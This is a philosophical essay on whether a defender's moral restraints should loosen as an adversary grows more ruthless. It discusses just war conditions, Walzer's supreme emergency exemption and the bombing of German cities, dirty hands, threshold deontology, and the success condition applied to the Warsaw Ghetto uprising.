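# Whether a Defender's Restraints Should Loosen as an Adversary Grows More Ruthless

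## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The ethics of defence concerns what a person or a state may do to stop an attack. Most of its rules limit how much force the defender may use and against whom. A restraint is a limit that a defender keeps on its own conduct even when breaking it might help the defender win. For example, an army may refuse to bomb a town full of enemy families, or a government may decline to make nerve gas. Some adversaries keep few restraints or none. They are ruthless, meaning that they will harm other people, or let their own people come to harm, to achieve their ends. Does an adversary's ruthlessness give the defender permission, or at least a good reason, to loosen its own restraints, meaning to give them up wholly or in part?

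### Two invaders

A small country has a larger neighbour that may invade. In one case, the neighbour's ruler wants tribute. He will install a governor, take a share of every harvest, and kill only those who fight him. In the other case, the ruler intends to massacre the population even if it surrenders. Both rulers command the same army, and the small country has the same chance of holding off either. May it do more to stop the second ruler than to stop the first?

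The adversary will kill to get his way in both versions, but the massacrer is a worse man than the tribute-taker, and losing to him is a worse outcome. These two differences don't always occur together, since a conqueror who intends no massacre might still bring a plague with his army. Some arguments for loosening restraints depend on how bad the adversary is, and others on how bad defeat would be.

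Philosophers have spent more effort on the tribute-taker because he is the harder case. Seth Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, uses him to argue against the view that the same principles govern killing in war and in ordinary life. Even on a permissive reading, those principles let a defender kill people who are not culpable for the threat only to protect vital interests, such as the interest in not being killed, tortured or raped. Repelling an army requires killing many such people, including frightened conscripts and bystanders. Lazar argues that a citizen's interest in who governs the territory is not vital, so ordinary morality forbids the small country to fight the tribute-taker. Almost everyone thinks that it may fight him, so Lazar concludes that the ordinary principles cannot be the whole ethics of war. The massacrer does not raise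 this problem, because he threatens lives directly.

Gerald Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, is less troubled. A ruler who will slaughter anyone in his way has shown how little his promises can be trusted, and once he has disarmed the country, nothing forces him to keep them. Lang also argues that a mugger who demands £50 on pain of death threatens his victim's money unconditionally and her life conditionally. She may not kill him to keep the £50, but she may shove him. If he responds by trying to kill her, she may use deadly force to defend her life. The obvious objection is that she could have handed over the money. Lang replies that the mugger's readiness to kill should not take away the right she already had to resist mildly.

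So the small country has a case in principle for deadly resistance to either invader. But Lang adds that its leaders should not make choices that will predictably end in mass slaughter, unless they suspect that their people face enslavement or mass killing anyway. An invader's ruthlessness does loosen this restraint, because a country facing massacre has less to lose by fighting.

### Three restraints, and who has a claim to them

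The proviso loosens the restraint on resisting at all. The country's own people have the strongest claim to that restraint. Soldiers fight under orders, and Lang argues that their lives are as precious as anyone else's, so their commanders may not sacrifice them for nothing. Civilians will die as well. Amy Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, gives the other side a claim too, calling a war without hope "suicidal" towards one's own state and "homicidal" towards the state one attacks.

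The small country also keeps restraints on how it treats innocent people, and it owes these restraints to those people themselves. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, imagines a woman whom two culpable attackers are trying to kill. She can kill them both, which gives her a 99 per cent chance of survival, or she can disable them harmlessly and survive for certain, but in a way that kills a bystander. McMahan holds that she must kill the attackers and accept the slightly worse odds. Making the attackers more wicked would not change this, because the bystander has no part in their wickedness. During the argument over the Gaza war of 2008–2009, Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit defended a demanding version of the same idea, that a commander should weigh the risk to enemy civilians as if they were citizens of his own state. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*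 examines their view.

Other restraints apply to building or using a dangerous technology, such as a nerve agent, an engineered germ, or an AI system that its makers cannot reliably control. Everyone an accident could harm has a claim to these restraints, including neutral countries and the defender's own population. That is one reason why "the enemy has no scruples" is an odd justification for dropping them. The risk of an accident in storage also doesn't depend on the enemy's scruples.

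Even the adversary has a claim not to be hurt more than defense requires. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), go further and hold that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid doing to him. A ruler's ruthlessness may well weaken his own claims, but it does not weaken those of a child in his capital. If the rule protecting the child ever gives way, it must be for some other reason, such as the number of lives at stake.

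### Ruthless, powerful, reckless

People who call an enemy dangerous may mean that he is ruthless, powerful, or reckless. Power is the ability to get one's way. Recklessness is willingness to run large risks of unintended disaster.

Sierra Leone's civil war in the 1990s illustrates the difference between ruthlessness and power. According to Eckert, both the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front and the government's own troops looted and attacked civilians. But the government's troops were so weak that the rebels held two-thirds of the country by the end of 1991 and came within twenty kilometres of the capital in 1995. In April 1995 the government hired a South African military company, Executive Outcomes. A small number of its men secured the capital and won back the mining areas, and in November 1996 the rebels signed a peace agreement that required the company to leave. By May 1997 a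 coup had toppled the elected government, and the new rulers sided with the rebels. The balance of power had shifted toward the government when the company was hired and shifted back after its contract ended. Eckert does not try to measure cruelty, but the company's arrival can explain why the rebels lost ground in 1995 without assuming that they had become less cruel.

The difference matters for the success condition, the requirement that force have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim. Lang worries that this condition favours bullies, because a bigger bully is harder to beat and so, apparently, harder to resist permissibly. This worry is about the adversary's size, since it would arise just as much with a huge but fairly restrained invader.

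Philosophers often discuss a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, but loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. She is neither ruthless nor reckless, and philosophers still dispute whether the pedestrian may kill her to save himself. McMahan says she has lost her right not to be killed, because she knowingly took up a risky activity. Quong says she keeps it, because everyone has reason to accept the practice of careful driving. If she were drunk, she would be reckless, but she would still wish nobody harm. A government is reckless in the same way if it bears its neighbours no ill will but keeps lethal germs behind a bad lock. A massacrer, by contrast, may be ruthless without being reckless, because he may plan with great care. The two call for different treatment. The careless government does not want a disaster, so a neighbour might persuade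 it to change with evidence of the danger or an offer of better locks. Evidence that people will die would not dissuade the massacrer, because he intends to kill them.

### The conditions of justified defence

Just war theory, a tradition meant to permit some wars while limiting all of them, has separate standards for deciding to go to war and for fighting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, reasonable prospects of success, proportionality and last resort. It lists three for fighting: discrimination between soldiers and civilians, proportionality and necessity.

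A war has a just cause if it is fought to avert the right kind of injury. On the traditional view, any invasion gives the defender a just cause, so an invasion by either of the imagined rulers would do so.

Defensive harm is necessary only if no less harmful means would work about as well, so necessity depends partly on each option's chance of success. Suppose that killing an attacker would give his victim a 90 per cent chance of survival. Killing him is necessary if breaking his arm would give her only a 10 per cent chance, but perhaps not if it would give her a 70 per cent chance. McMahan concludes that the necessary option is the one with the best trade-off between harm prevented and harm caused, which need not be the one most likely to work. On this view, a defender in danger is not always permitted to use the surest method.

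Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm prevented. A woman who can stop a slap only with a flamethrower must put up with the slap. How much harm is excessive depends on who suffers it, and in particular on whether that person is liable to it. A person is liable to a harm if, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to suffer it. A would-be murderer is liable to be killed by his victim, so he has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no right to fight back. A railway workman who dies because someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five other people has lost no such right. If diverting the trolley is permissible, that is because his death is the lesser evil, and a lesser-evil justification requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm done. McMahan calls the limit on harming liable people narrow proportionality and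 the limit on harming everyone else wide proportionality.

Liability differs from desert, though the two are easy to confuse. On McMahan's account, a person can deserve a harm that benefits nobody, but is liable to a harm only if inflicting it helps to prevent or repair some other harm. Other philosophers deny that this condition is part of liability. If McMahan is right, showing that an attacker deserves a harm does not establish that the defender may inflict it.

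The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war treats the success condition as a step in assessing proportionality. Killing that achieves nothing is hard to defend, but a country with poor odds may still have no better option than to fight, and in that case the condition no longer applies.

Noncombatant immunity, traditionally called "discrimination", is the rule against deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. Its usual defence is that civilians have done nothing to lose their rights, and its best-known exception is what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a danger so imminent and terrible that the rule may give way. Some philosophers doubt the defence, because in modern industrial countries as much as a quarter of the population works in war-related industries, and others pay taxes and vote. It is hard to say how large a contribution should make someone liable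 to attack. If small contributions are enough, many civilians are fair targets, but if only large ones are, so many soldiers do little or nothing in battle that many of them would not be. Wherever the threshold belongs, a ruler's ruthlessness does not obviously make his subjects more liable. Subjects of a ruler willing to sacrifice them often have less say in his wars than the citizens of a mild democracy, and so less responsibility for them.

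The two sets of conditions are separate, so answering one question does not answer the other. The small country may be fully justified in fighting an enemy who commits massacres and still have no right to poison the wells of his cities.

### Five reasons for loosening, and the thought against them

Five reasons for loosening recur in arguments about ruthless enemies.

- Higher stakes: the worse the defeat, the more harm a defender may do to prevent it.
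- Need: restraints make it harder to win, and a defender cannot afford that handicap against an enemy who keeps none.
- Forfeiture: a ruthless attacker loses rights that a milder attacker would keep.
- Lapsed reciprocity: the rules of war are a bargain, and one side's breach frees the other.
- Incentives: loosening a restraint, or threatening to, gives the adversary a reason to behave better, whereas unconditional restraint lets him profit from his violations.

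These arguments overlap. On forfeiture, McMahan and several others think that a more culpable attacker is liable to more defensive harm than one with a partial excuse. Quong answers with two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild pressure from other people. He finds it hard to believe that a victim may use more force against the mugger who is under no pressure, and concludes that liability depends on the importance of the right under threat. If he is right, the massacrer is liable to more defensive harm than the tribute-taker because of what he threatens to do, and his cruelty does not itself add to his liability. Much of the argument from forfeiture would then reduce to the argument from higher stakes.

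History seems to support the appeal to need. The Strategy Bridge's *Burning the Village to Save It* (2016) lists methods that the laws of war now prohibit: the deliberate bombing of civilians (which it considers fundamental to British survival in the Second World War), NATO's chemical weapons, and the mass resettlement of villagers in Malaya. It argues that those who obey such laws must admit that obedience makes an enemy harder to overcome. But it advises looking for new methods, and warns states against persuading themselves that they can ignore the rules.

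The opposing argument is that a rule does not restrain someone who drops it whenever it puts him at a disadvantage. Courts have said so in cases where the disadvantage was real, or where the defendants claimed it was. In 1948 the American tribunal that tried officials of the Krupp arms firm held that the rules of war exist for just such emergencies, and that letting a belligerent disregard them whenever he considers his own situation critical would abolish them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the passage in its casebook. The same year, German commanders on trial for killing hostages pleaded military necessity. The judges answered that necessity permits force only "subject to the laws of war", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949).

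Israel's Supreme Court took a similar position while taking the threat seriously. On 6 September 1999, it ruled unanimously that the security service had no authority to shake suspects, hold them in painful positions or deprive them of sleep, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Supreme Court* (1999) records. The ruling concerned what the law at the time allowed, but in the closing passage, reprinted in My Jewish Learning's *Prisoner Rights vs. National Security*, the court made the broader claim that a democracy must often fight "with one hand tied behind its back" and still has the upper hand. The court acknowledged that restraint is a disadvantage, but its prediction that the democracy will win anyway needs evidence.

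The simple thought counts most strongly against the argument from need. Every restraint is a disadvantage on some occasion, so the fact that one is a disadvantage now cannot be enough to cancel it. The simple thought counts less against the other reasons. The Krupp tribunal objected to a belligerent who sets the rules aside at his "sole discretion", but a restraint can have an exception that does not depend on his discretion. Suppose the small country undertakes to lay no mines in the border river for as long as its neighbour lays none. It has accepted a real limit, even though the limit may lapse, because the neighbour knows the condition and can see whether it still holds. If the country had undertaken to lay no mines until mines would be useful, the neighbour would have learned nothing about what the country was going to do.

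## Higher stakes: supreme emergency and the sliding scale

The strongest case for loosening restraints begins with what will happen if the defender loses. A more ruthless enemy will do worse things if he wins. Moral rules, even the rule against killing innocent people, give way when keeping them would allow a great enough harm. So the rules should give way sooner when the enemy is more ruthless.

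The premise about what a ruthless enemy will do is often true, but an enemy's methods are a poor guide to his aims. A government might shell hospitals and starve its prisoners to annex a single valley. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, takes a somewhat similar view of Japan in 1945. President Truman defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima partly by citing the attack on Pearl Harbor and the American prisoners whom the Japanese had starved, beaten and executed. Without disputing these charges, Walzer replies that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion", that the Americans had to defeat them but did not need to crush them completely, and that the people of Hiroshima had done nothing to make themselves targets.

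Benbaji (2010) points out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Walzer's case for bombing German cities early in the war would stand even if German forces had kept every rule of war, because it rests on the regime Nazi Germany would have imposed after winning. On this argument, cruelty on the battlefield matters only as evidence of what the enemy would do after a victory.

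The other premise, that rules give way to great harms, leaves open whether they do so gradually or all at once.

### A slope or a cliff

Walzer calls the gradual version the sliding scale, "the more justice, the more right", meaning that an army with a better cause may break more of the rules. He finds a hint of the idea in John Rawls, who wrote that a country with a doubtful right to fight is under tighter limits than one defending itself. Walzer also restates the scale in terms of outcomes, so that the greater the injustice likely to follow from the defender's defeat, the more rules he may break. This version applies directly to ruthless enemies because it ties the defender's freedom to how bad their victory would be.

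Walzer rejects the sliding scale because soldiers who merely believe that their cause is just will use it as readily as those who are right, and because it lets them do terrible things with a clear conscience. He also asks who suffers from the extra freedom. In the first winter of the Second World War, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, wanted to cut off the Swedish iron ore that reached Germany through neutral Norway. "Small nations must not tie our hands," he told the Cabinet. He thought it absurd that Germany should break the law and then shelter behind Britain's respect for it. Britain mined Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had been watching the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day.

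Walzer answers that the law of neutrality mainly protected Norwegians, and only incidentally Germans. Britain's cause, however good, could not give it a right to risk Norwegian lives unless the Norwegians had lost a right of their own, and they had done nothing to lose it. The same reply works against most appeals to an enemy's ruthlessness, because loosening the restraints usually harms people other than that enemy.

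Yet Walzer allows an exception to the rules. His maxim is to "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall", and until then the just and the unjust fight under exactly the same rules. A danger counts as a supreme emergency only if it is both grave and imminent, with no other way of averting it. By grave he means "of an unusual and horrifying kind", as Nazism was. Losing a province or paying an indemnity is not grave enough. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, had predicted in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Walzer replies that every losing side has its back to the wall, and that what matters is what defeat would bring.

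If ten possible enemies were ranked from least to most terrible in victory, the sliding scale would let a defender do slightly more against the fourth than against the third. On Walzer's view, an enemy's greater ruthlessness doesn't loosen the rules over most of this range, so the same rules bind defenders facing the third, the fourth and the seventh. The rule against killing civilians gives way only against the ninth or tenth, and only when defeat is close. It then gives way completely, and the killing need only be useful and proportionate.

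Even extreme ruthlessness does not by itself justify loosening a defender's restraints. The Nazis were at least as ruthless in April 1940 as they were that September, but Walzer condemns the mining of Norwegian waters because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain was hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. In his view, the permission to override those restraints arose a few months later because France had fallen.

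Errors of judgment are more dangerous under a supreme emergency exception than under a sliding scale. A defender who slightly misjudges his place on a sliding scale does slightly too much, but one who wrongly believes that he faces a supreme emergency may destroy a city.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. In June 1940, when France surrendered, Bomber Command's orders still required crews to identify a target and aim at it, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By September Churchill, the prime minister, believed that "the bombers alone" could provide the means of victory. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, new orders told crews simply to aim at the centre of a city.

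Britain bombed cities partly because its bombers could hit little else. They could operate effectively only at night, with poor navigational equipment. The Butt Report of August 1941 compared crews' claims with photographs taken during their raids. Walzer gives its main figures without naming it. About two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the aircraft sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. After this, no commander could honestly say that he was aiming at a factory and that the ruined streets around it were an unfortunate side effect, since, as Walzer observes, the factory could be expected to survive.

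British leaders could have stopped the bombing, or used the bombers to support troops while waiting for better equipment, and some officers pressed for this. Instead, they planned for the destruction that the bombers could actually cause. By early 1942 the orders were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended bombing working-class housing, and calculated that the raids could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. A group of scientists attacked his calculations. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command that February, resisted every attempt to use his aircraft for anything else, but he sometimes failed. Before the invasion of France in June 1944, for example, specific military targets took priority over cities.

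Walzer rejects the defence that Britain was paying Germany back. Churchill told the country that the people of London would vote to give the Germans "the measure, and more than the measure" of what they had suffered. But in a 1941 opinion poll, support for reprisal raids was strongest, at about three-quarters, in Cumberland, Westmorland and the North Riding of Yorkshire, rural areas that had hardly been bombed. In central London, it was 45 per cent.

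Walzer does accept a defence of the bombing for the two years from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when German armies were winning everywhere and Bomber Command was the only force with which Britain could attack Germany itself. The bombing was certain to involve a crime, the killing of innocent people, but it might help prevent an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. Walzer doesn't claim to know how much it improved Britain's chances. He thinks that a British leader who had looked hard for alternatives and found none had to order it.

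By July 1942 the excuse no longer held. Churchill himself wrote that month that bombing had been the plan for victory "when we were fighting alone", and that Russia's damage to the German army and America's entry into the war had since opened other possibilities. Walzer thinks the attacks on cities should have stopped then, but they grew heavier. In February 1945, when the war was nearly won, the bombers burned Dresden, and the offensive went on until April. Harris argued that the raids would shorten the war and save lives overall. But once Germany was no longer likely to win, the raids could affect only how soon the Allies won and with what losses, and Walzer does not accept these as reasons for killing civilians. The great majority of the Germans killed by the city bombing died after the emergency had passed. Walzer puts the total killed at about 300,000, and Igor Primoratz, in the Stanford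 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007), puts it at about 600,000.

Careful readers disagree about when the emergency ended, which is awkward for Walzer. Primoratz dates the end to early 1943. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* places it at roughly the end of 1941, before Cherwell had made his calculation. If philosophers with all the records choose dates more than a year apart, a war cabinet is unlikely to see clearly when the emergency has ended. Even on Walzer's own dates, the policy of deliberately bombing workers' houses had an excuse for only a few months of the roughly three years it lasted.

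### Murder in a good cause

Walzer holds that German civilians kept their rights, which "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and he calls commanders who override them "murderers, though in a good cause". This is the problem of dirty hands, in which a leader does wrong because refusing would be worse, and is still guilty of it.

Walzer named the problem of dirty hands in a 1973 article, where he set a much lower threshold. His examples included a leader who has a suspect tortured in the hope of finding bombs that would kill hundreds of people, and a decent candidate who bribes a corrupt local boss for votes. He later wrote that nothing less than the death of a community would be enough. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, report an interview in which Walzer agreed that the threshold is lower in peacetime than in war. They say it is higher in war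 because acts of war kill vast numbers of innocent people.

Many philosophers think the idea is confused, because the same act cannot be both right and wrong. Kai Nielsen, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils has done the right thing and is not guilty, even if he feels guilty.

The disagreement has practical consequences, as the treatment of Harris after the war suggests. He did not receive a peerage, though other well-known commanders did. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. Walzer admits that this was hard on men who had done what they were told, and he would have preferred Churchill to say openly that the bombing was a wrong. He still thinks the snub helped a little to restore the rule. If Nielsen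 is right, there was nothing to restore, since nobody who bombed out of real necessity had broken a rule that applied to him. On Walzer's view, a defender who is driven to break a restraint by an enemy's ruthlessness is still bound by it and must account for the breach afterwards.

### Whether a rule with a threshold is still a rule

Walzer's position resembles threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists allow no exceptions, whereas moderates say that each rule holds until the harm from following it passes a threshold. Thomas Nagel once suggested, as an illustration, that killing one innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent something like the deaths of fifty. On those figures, a defender may kill one person to save fifty but not forty-nine. Any exact number looks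 arbitrary, and few moderates offer one.

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argues that people who think this way aren't deontologists. Suppose that terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Smilansky says that punishing him might be the right decision, but that nobody can make it as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice. Whoever decides to do it has put consequences above justice. Smilansky would call such a person a pluralist, someone who cares about both and sometimes puts one first, sometimes the other.

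Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, replies that this makes the mixture sound much more even than it is. With thresholds as high as Nagel's, a moderate and an absolutist will agree about almost every case they meet. Moderates also begin with the rule, set its threshold according to how serious the rule is, and consider consequences only when these are severe. Cook concedes that someone who set the thresholds low might really be a pluralist.

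Cook is persuasive about the name, since a view that forbids killing one person to save forty-nine is hardly half consequentialist. But Smilansky is right that a defender who has passed the threshold can no longer appeal to the rule. He can justify the killing only by the harm it would prevent, so he has to show that it is likely to prevent that harm.

Cook adds that most moderates set different thresholds for different rules, since it takes less to justify a lie than a murder. This blurs the contrast between the slope and the cliff. If each restraint has its own cliff, then as the stakes rise a defender may first deceive, later seize neutral property, and only at the very end kill civilians. His restraints loosen in steps, and a more ruthless enemy may well raise the stakes enough to remove one or two of the lesser ones. Walzer would keep the steps few, because he thinks the rules of war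 already allow for the ordinary extremities of combat.

### Who may plead an emergency

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady has argued against Walzer that if a British prime minister could plead supreme emergency, it is hard to see why a guerrilla leader could not. Bertram (2005) takes up this point in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*. The cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi had defended Palestinian suicide bombings on the ground that the Palestinians had no other means of confronting their enemies. Bertram thinks this was false, but it is the same kind of reason as Walzer's. Walzer nevertheless condemns such bombings, while being notably lenient toward statesmen who must decide under uncertainty. Bertram and Coady both conclude that nobody may make the plea, since the alternative is to allow it to anyone whose case the facts support.

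*Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency, arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and fits the value he places on political community. That value explains why a nation may do what a threatened individual may not, but it doesn't favour states. A people without a state can also face massacre, and on Walzer's reasoning it should be able to claim the same exemption if it meets the same standard of proof.

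*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers the possibility that if the plea is open to everyone, it may be open to the ruthless side as well. A regime that has persuaded itself that its nation faces extinction will think it passes both tests. Coady, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that the appeal is "too dangerous to be allowed" as a public justification, however rare the cases are meant to be. Stephen Nathanson similarly argues that an absolute ban on attacking civilians would have better consequences than a ban with an exception for emergencies, because people would stretch the exception. Brad Hooker, who also chooses rules by their consequences, disagrees. He thinks the best set of rules would include one requiring people to prevent disaster, even if that means breaking another rule.

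### Whether numbers matter

Daniel Statman objects to the reasoning behind the exemption. In his example, as Benbaji sets it out, a large and evil country is about to exterminate a small and decent one but threatens nobody else. The small country can save itself only with weapons that will kill more innocent people than it has citizens. Most people who accept supreme emergency would let it use them. But if the exemption is justified because killing civilians is the lesser evil, it should not cover this case, since more innocent people would die than would be saved. Walzer himself noticed the difficulty. He doubted that the exemption was "only a matter of arithmetic", because large nations would then have a stronger claim to it than small ones.

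Statman suggests that people are thinking of self-defence, where numbers matter much less. A victim may kill ten murderers to save her own life. Self-defence also explains why the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, however many New Yorkers that would save, since Libya is not attacking anyone. But self-defence, as Statman understands it, permits killing only those who bear some responsibility for the threat. A German street cleaner did not bear enough responsibility, and a German child bore none. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

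Benbaji tries to rescue it by counting violations of rights as well as deaths, and by treating a violation as worse the more contempt it expresses. An ordinary murderer who kills for money knows, or could know, that his victim has rights. The Nazis denied that their victims had any, and built a plan for the world on that denial. Benbaji calls such killing dehumanizing and thinks it so much worse than other wrongful killing that a country may prevent it even by killing more people than it saves, as long as it does not deny the humanity of those it kills. His argument does not permit a country to do the same to stop the asteroid, because deaths from an asteroid express no contempt for the victims.

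This is the only defence of the exemption considered here on which the enemy's attitude matters in itself, apart from how much harm he will do. It still does not make ruthlessness the test, because a conqueror who slaughters thousands for their gold may be utterly ruthless without believing that they have no rights. It also has the odd result that a people threatened by fanatics is permitted to do far more to survive than a people threatened by bandits, even when both face extermination.

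Benbaji himself raises another difficulty, which he takes up elsewhere. If killing tens of thousands of civilians is justified to prevent dehumanizing murder on a vast scale, then killing a few should be justified to prevent such murder on a small scale. The sharp threshold would disappear, and the reasoning meant to support supreme emergency would lead back to the sliding scale.

### A narrower exemption

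Primoratz keeps the idea of a threshold but sets it higher than Walzer does. He has criticised Walzer's account in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he argues that Walzer conflates two kinds of danger. Walzer begins with the Nazis, who planned to exterminate and enslave whole peoples, but ends by speaking of any threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz distinguishes the political disaster of a people losing its independence from the moral disaster of a people facing extermination or expulsion from its land, and holds that only a moral disaster could justify deliberately killing innocent people.

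On Walzer's broader wording, the ruler who wants tribute might create a supreme emergency, because he will end the small country's freedom. On Primoratz's view, only the ruler who intends a massacre could create one. Primoratz's threshold seems better, because if losing independence were enough, almost every war of conquest would qualify as a supreme emergency, and the rule protecting civilians would lapse in many of the wars it exists for.

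Primoratz also rejects the wager. He thinks that Walzer, in stressing how terrible the danger is, forgets how terrible it is to attack civilians. For Primoratz, the defender needs very good grounds for believing that attacking civilians will prevent the disaster and that nothing else will. He suspects that there may never have been a case that met both conditions.

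## Whether resistance must have a reasonable chance of success

Primoratz requires very good evidence of success before a defender kills civilians. Under just war theory, even a defender who means to fight only the invader's army must meet a weaker standard, a reasonable chance of winning the war. Nobody has fixed a figure, but Lang takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low". Against a strong enough enemy, this condition rules out resisting at all. If it has no exceptions, it does so even for a people facing extermination.

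The condition was a later addition to the just war tradition. *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* (Neilsen, 2023) points out that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas did not include it. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, came close when he held that no war is just if it does the commonwealth more harm than good, however good its cause. His older contemporary Cardinal Cajetan wanted a ruler to be morally certain of victory before declaring war. Francisco Suárez, writing early in the seventeenth century, thought this far too strict, because rulers can hardly ever be certain and a weak state could never make war on a strong one. He wanted a ruler who starts a war to have roughly even odds or better, but he exempted defenders because they fight from necessity.

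The American Catholic bishops restated the condition in *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons. They meant it to rule out hopeless resistance, but they added that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be a "proportionate" witness. International law has never adopted the condition. The United Nations Charter recognises an attacked state's right to defend itself and does not mention its chances of success.

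Some recent philosophers have been stricter than Suárez or the bishops. Neilsen calls them revisionists, meaning that they judge killing in war by the standards of private life. One of them, Helen Frowe, thinks it wrong to send soldiers into a war they will very probably lose, even in self-defence. The reasoning is humane, since a futile war achieves almost nothing to weigh against the deaths it causes. But the same reasoning has disturbing implications for a single victim.

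### The victim who cannot win

Statman set out the difficulty in a 2008 article that Hereth quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors* (2022). Hurting people is normally wrong, but hurting an attacker in self-defence is permissible because it protects the victim. If hurting the attacker will not protect her, she cannot appeal to self-defence. She also cannot call the harm necessary, because an act must be "a resort", in Statman's phrase, before it can be a last resort. On this reasoning, a victim who knows that she cannot stop the attack must submit without hurting her attacker.

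Statman's test case is the Warsaw Ghetto. In April 1943 the Jews who remained there took up arms against deportation to the death camp at Treblinka. They did not expect to beat the Germans or to survive. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". The success condition implies that self-defence did not justify them in killing the soldiers who had come to send them to their deaths, a conclusion that hardly anyone can believe.

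A more lenient version of the condition requires only a reasonable belief that the defence will work. People who reasonably expect to succeed but fail can meet this condition, but the ghetto fighters did not believe their defence would work.

Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, lists several quick answers that most writers on the subject reject. One is that the fighters did wrong but deserve no blame, but people who admire the uprising don't think it was a wrong that needs excusing. Another is that killing the soldiers was justified because it would deter others, but the fighters' right to resist surely did not depend on whether news of it would get out. A third is that the soldiers deserved to die. Many of them may have, but a theory of defence then has to explain why private people may execute them.

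### Fighting for honour

Statman's answer is to keep the success condition but change what the victim has to succeed at. An attacker who overpowers someone threatens her body and also her honour, because he treats her as a thing to be used. Even if she cannot save her life, she may be able to show him, herself and anyone watching that she is not a thing. Statman thinks determined resistance almost always achieves this, even when it is otherwise hopeless. McMahan and Frowe have accepted versions of the idea, though McMahan prefers to speak of dignity and Frowe of moral standing.

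Hereth replies with a dilemma. If victims who do not fight lose their honour, then the Jews who went to Treblinka without resisting had less honour than those who shot back, and rape victims who did not struggle had less than those who did. Hereth finds this repugnant. If victims who do not fight keep their honour, then nobody needed to use force to protect it, and the harm to the attacker was unnecessary.

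Statman (2023), in *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense*, defends his solution against the criticism. The repugnant half of the dilemma may be less bad than it sounds, since an attacker might damage a victim's honour through no fault of hers. The other half is harder to escape. If honour needs protecting, the victim can usually protect it more gently than by breaking a wrist, and necessity requires the gentlest means that works. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, doubts that force does much to protect honour. He thinks a man saves his honour by his attitude to what is coming, and that a few futile shots add nothing.

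It is also hard to say how much harm a victim may inflict to defend her honour. A gross insult threatens a person's honour, but she may not break the insulter's arm over it. Statman proposes measuring the permitted force by the physical attack, but only where the victim cannot stop that attack. He admits that this is odd. Frowe holds that a more serious attack poses a greater threat to the victim's standing, and that this threat counts in addition to the attack. Flanigan tests her view with a beating that would put the victim in a wheelchair for a long time, accompanied by an affront 40 per cent as bad as the beating. He stipulates that neither alone would justify killing the attacker, but that the two together are as serious as death. Frowe's view then implies that the victim may kill an attacker who was not going to kill her.

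If Frowe is right, ruthlessness matters in itself, because a victim may use more force against an attacker who despises her than against one who attacks her just as violently for money. Flanigan compares an attacker who yells "you are a cockroach" with one who simply wants money, and sees no difference in how much force each victim may use. Others may see one. But it would also be strange if the right to resist depended on an attacker's contempt, because a victim whose attacker was merely greedy would then have to submit, even though she is just as helpless.

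### Doing without the condition

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, denies that self-defence has to succeed at anything. He begins with an example from Statman, in which five men are about to rape a woman who has two bullets. Shooting two of them will not frighten off the rest, and will probably make them crueller. Statman thinks the success condition forbids her to shoot. Steinhoff replies that she succeeds very well, because she prevents two of the men from raping her.

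This answer works well for that example, in which each man would commit a separate assault. It works less well for the ghetto, where a fighter who killed one soldier would still be killed by another.

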